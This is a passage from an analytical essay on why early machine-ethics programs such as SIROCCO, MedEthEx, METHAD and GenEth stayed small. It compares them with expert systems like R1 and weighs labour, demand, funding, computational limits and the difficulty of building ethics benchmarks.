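Two researchers built SIROCCO and three built MedEthEx, while DEC had 12 people working on R1 by the end of its first year in use. A team of two or three can do little more than show that an idea works.

It is also doubtful that many hospitals wanted what the medical programs offered. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) examines more than ten years of ethics consultations at a German university hospital that follows a facilitation approach, in which consultants help the people involved reach a decision and may or may not recommend one. Nagao and colleagues' American and Japanese experts appeared to work in the same way. If consultants often give no recommendation, a program that outputs "try again" or "0.3" is of little use to them. A list of questions or a set of similar cases would help more, and Truth-Teller and SIROCCO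 were designed to provide something like that.

There was some money for machine ethics, but most of it went to other kinds of machine ethics research. According to Wikipedia's *Machine ethics*, the US Office of Naval Research announced in 2014 that it would give university researchers $7.5 million over five years to study the ethics of autonomous robots. That is $1.5 million a year, about 6 percent of DEC's estimated annual savings from R1. More recently, the Viennese research fund WWTF has said that getting norms into a form machines can use is a central open problem. It funds a project that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, automatically instead of by hand.

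Weak demand for the ethics programs may have been partly a result of their forms and transcription languages, in which case it is not a separate explanation from labour. Krohmal reported that clinicians have begun to ask chatbots about ethical decisions, so some demand exists when asking takes only a few sentences. The doctors who declined to type 50 or 60 answers for MYCIN might have accepted its advice if getting it had taken no work.

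Lack of money is also too easy an explanation. Most academic prototypes in any field never grow, so a shortage of funds would be as likely to stop a program with excellent prospects as one that could never have worked.

### Small on purpose

Some of the builders would say the systems were small by design. Rauch (2025) notes in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* that SIROCCO and MedEthEx were each tied to one domain and designed to help people decide. The Andersons argued for narrow domains because they wanted machines to act only where ethicists agree.

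Stenseke adds a reason from the theory of computation. He analysed decision problems posed by duty-based ethics, consequentialism and virtue ethics, and found nearly all of them intractable, meaning that the number of steps needed to solve them grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For example, an agent that can do or not do each of 30 things has over a billion (2³⁰) combinations to consider, and each further option doubles the number. Stenseke concludes that a moral theory shouldn't require an agent to solve problems that it lacks the resources to solve.

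A small domain avoids this difficulty and is easier to check. MedEthEx, for example, had only 18 possible cases to check. Stenseke also thinks that designers must fit a machine to the place where it will work, because today's technology doesn't allow one general moral machine for every environment. A classroom robot and a self-driving car have different information and actions available to them.

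These reasons justify a narrow subject, but not a small number of cases. The Andersons expected more cases to improve their driving rule, Meier and colleagues wanted hundreds more for METHAD, and SIROCCO's builders set up a web site to collect them. Only MedEthEx was both small and complete within its subject. Computation did not hold the others back either, since most of them compared only two options at a time.

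Much of the wider field worked on problems that nobody would choose for a useful product. According to Stenseke, who cites the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) by Tolmeijer and colleagues, most programs run in narrow virtual environments on one or a few "toy dilemmas". *A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* (2026) gives examples, including whether it is ethical to give a girl flowers and whether to bake someone a cake or kill them. Such problems can show that a program runs, but they are too unlike each other to allow comparisons between programs.

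### What expert systems had that ethics programs lacked

Expert systems also had to deal with tacit knowledge and disagreeing specialists, yet some of them grew large. At DEC, R1's mistakes came to light without anyone looking for them. When R1 left out a part, the computer didn't work and somebody filed a report, which gave the specialists something definite to correct. If MedEthEx wrongly advised a doctor to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, there might be no sign of the mistake, because the patient would get worse whether or not the advice was right.

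Hospitals have only indirect ways to judge ethics advice. Relias Media's *How Effective Is Ethics?* mentions shorter hospital stays and families who felt heard. Both are good, but a family can be satisfied with bad advice. Schmitz and colleagues describe an "astonishing lack of evidence" across the field of ethics consultation.

Some philosophers think that no measure of correctness is possible. LaCroix and Luccioni argued in 2025 that nobody can build a benchmark (a set of test questions with a scoring rule) for whether an AI system is ethical. Researchers have often tried to build such benchmarks from dilemmas like the trolley problem. In one version, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, he can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge. A theory that counts only consequences recommends acting in both versions, while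 a Kantian theory forbids at least the push. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man.

Philosophers invented these cases to bring out such conflicts. Anyone who turns them into a test has to mark one answer as correct, and so takes a side in the dispute that the cases were meant to expose. LaCroix and Luccioni contrast this with ordinary benchmarks. Widely used datasets have labelling errors in 3.3 percent of entries on average, but people can find those errors by looking at the picture again. No such check exists for the footbridge case. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather ask whose values a system follows, and for MedEthEx and METHAD that at least is clear, because their builders named their sources. Stenseke planned a moral benchmark himself but came to doubt that it could work, because machines built on different theories for different environments aren't comparable.

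This argument is weaker for programs that only predict what an authority will say. Courts have no laboratory test for a right decision either, but researchers could check CATO's factors against their rulings. SIROCCO's builders could also check its suggestions against the board's citations. So at least one ethics program stayed small even though it had a reasonable substitute for an outcome.

The ethical reasoning programs had no equivalent of DEC, which paid for years of upkeep on R1 because the program saved it money. MYCIN also lacked lasting support. Researchers could check its prescriptions, but its medical funding ran out. R1 had both a check on its answers and a company that profited from it, and it grew to 6,200 rules. Four or five programs can't prove much, but they suggest that a way to find mistakes is not enough unless someone also gains from correcting them.

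### Evidence that separates the explanations

The low numbers of cases, the lack of users and the toy dilemmas fit all five explanations, so they don't help to choose between them. One would expect toy dilemmas from small teams, from teams that lacked time to encode anything larger, and from teams that kept to cases with an obvious answer.

SIROCCO is the most useful program for telling these explanations apart. It had hundreds of decided cases to draw on, a single authority to settle them, and a vocabulary that had apparently stopped growing, so a lack of agreement or vocabulary can't explain why it stayed at 64 cases. Its builders also wanted it to grow. The remaining explanations are the labour of transcribing cases and the lack of anyone to pay for it. ProEthica confirms the labour explanation, because the number of cases rose once a model did the transcription.

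Scoring GenEth's six driving cases was quick, so the work of scoring doesn't explain why there were so few. The hard part was thinking of cases that would show where the rule was wrong, like the one with a pedestrian in the driver's path. That takes an ethicist's attention more than data entry time. A language model that fills in forms wouldn't help with this, but one that proposes difficult cases might.

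The reason METHAD stayed small is less clear. Its form took longer to fill in than GenEth's, but some of its cases also came without a suggested solution. It probably stayed small because decided cases were scarce, as hospital ethics has no body that publishes its opinions the way the engineering board does.

Two inexpensive tests would further separate the remaining explanations. Several ethicists could first encode the same 50 stories independently, then give verdicts from a shared set of scores. If their own scores differed but their verdicts agreed, the problem would be the features. If their scores matched but their verdicts differed, they would either disagree about how to weigh the features or be considering something the features leave out, and their reasons would usually show which.

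Rauch found that evaluators with engineering training considered each of ProEthica's five ways of presenting a case helpful, but they were taking part in a study and had no decision to make. The real test of demand is whether an ethics board chooses to use the program for a case on its agenda, now that its members no longer have to do most of the transcription.
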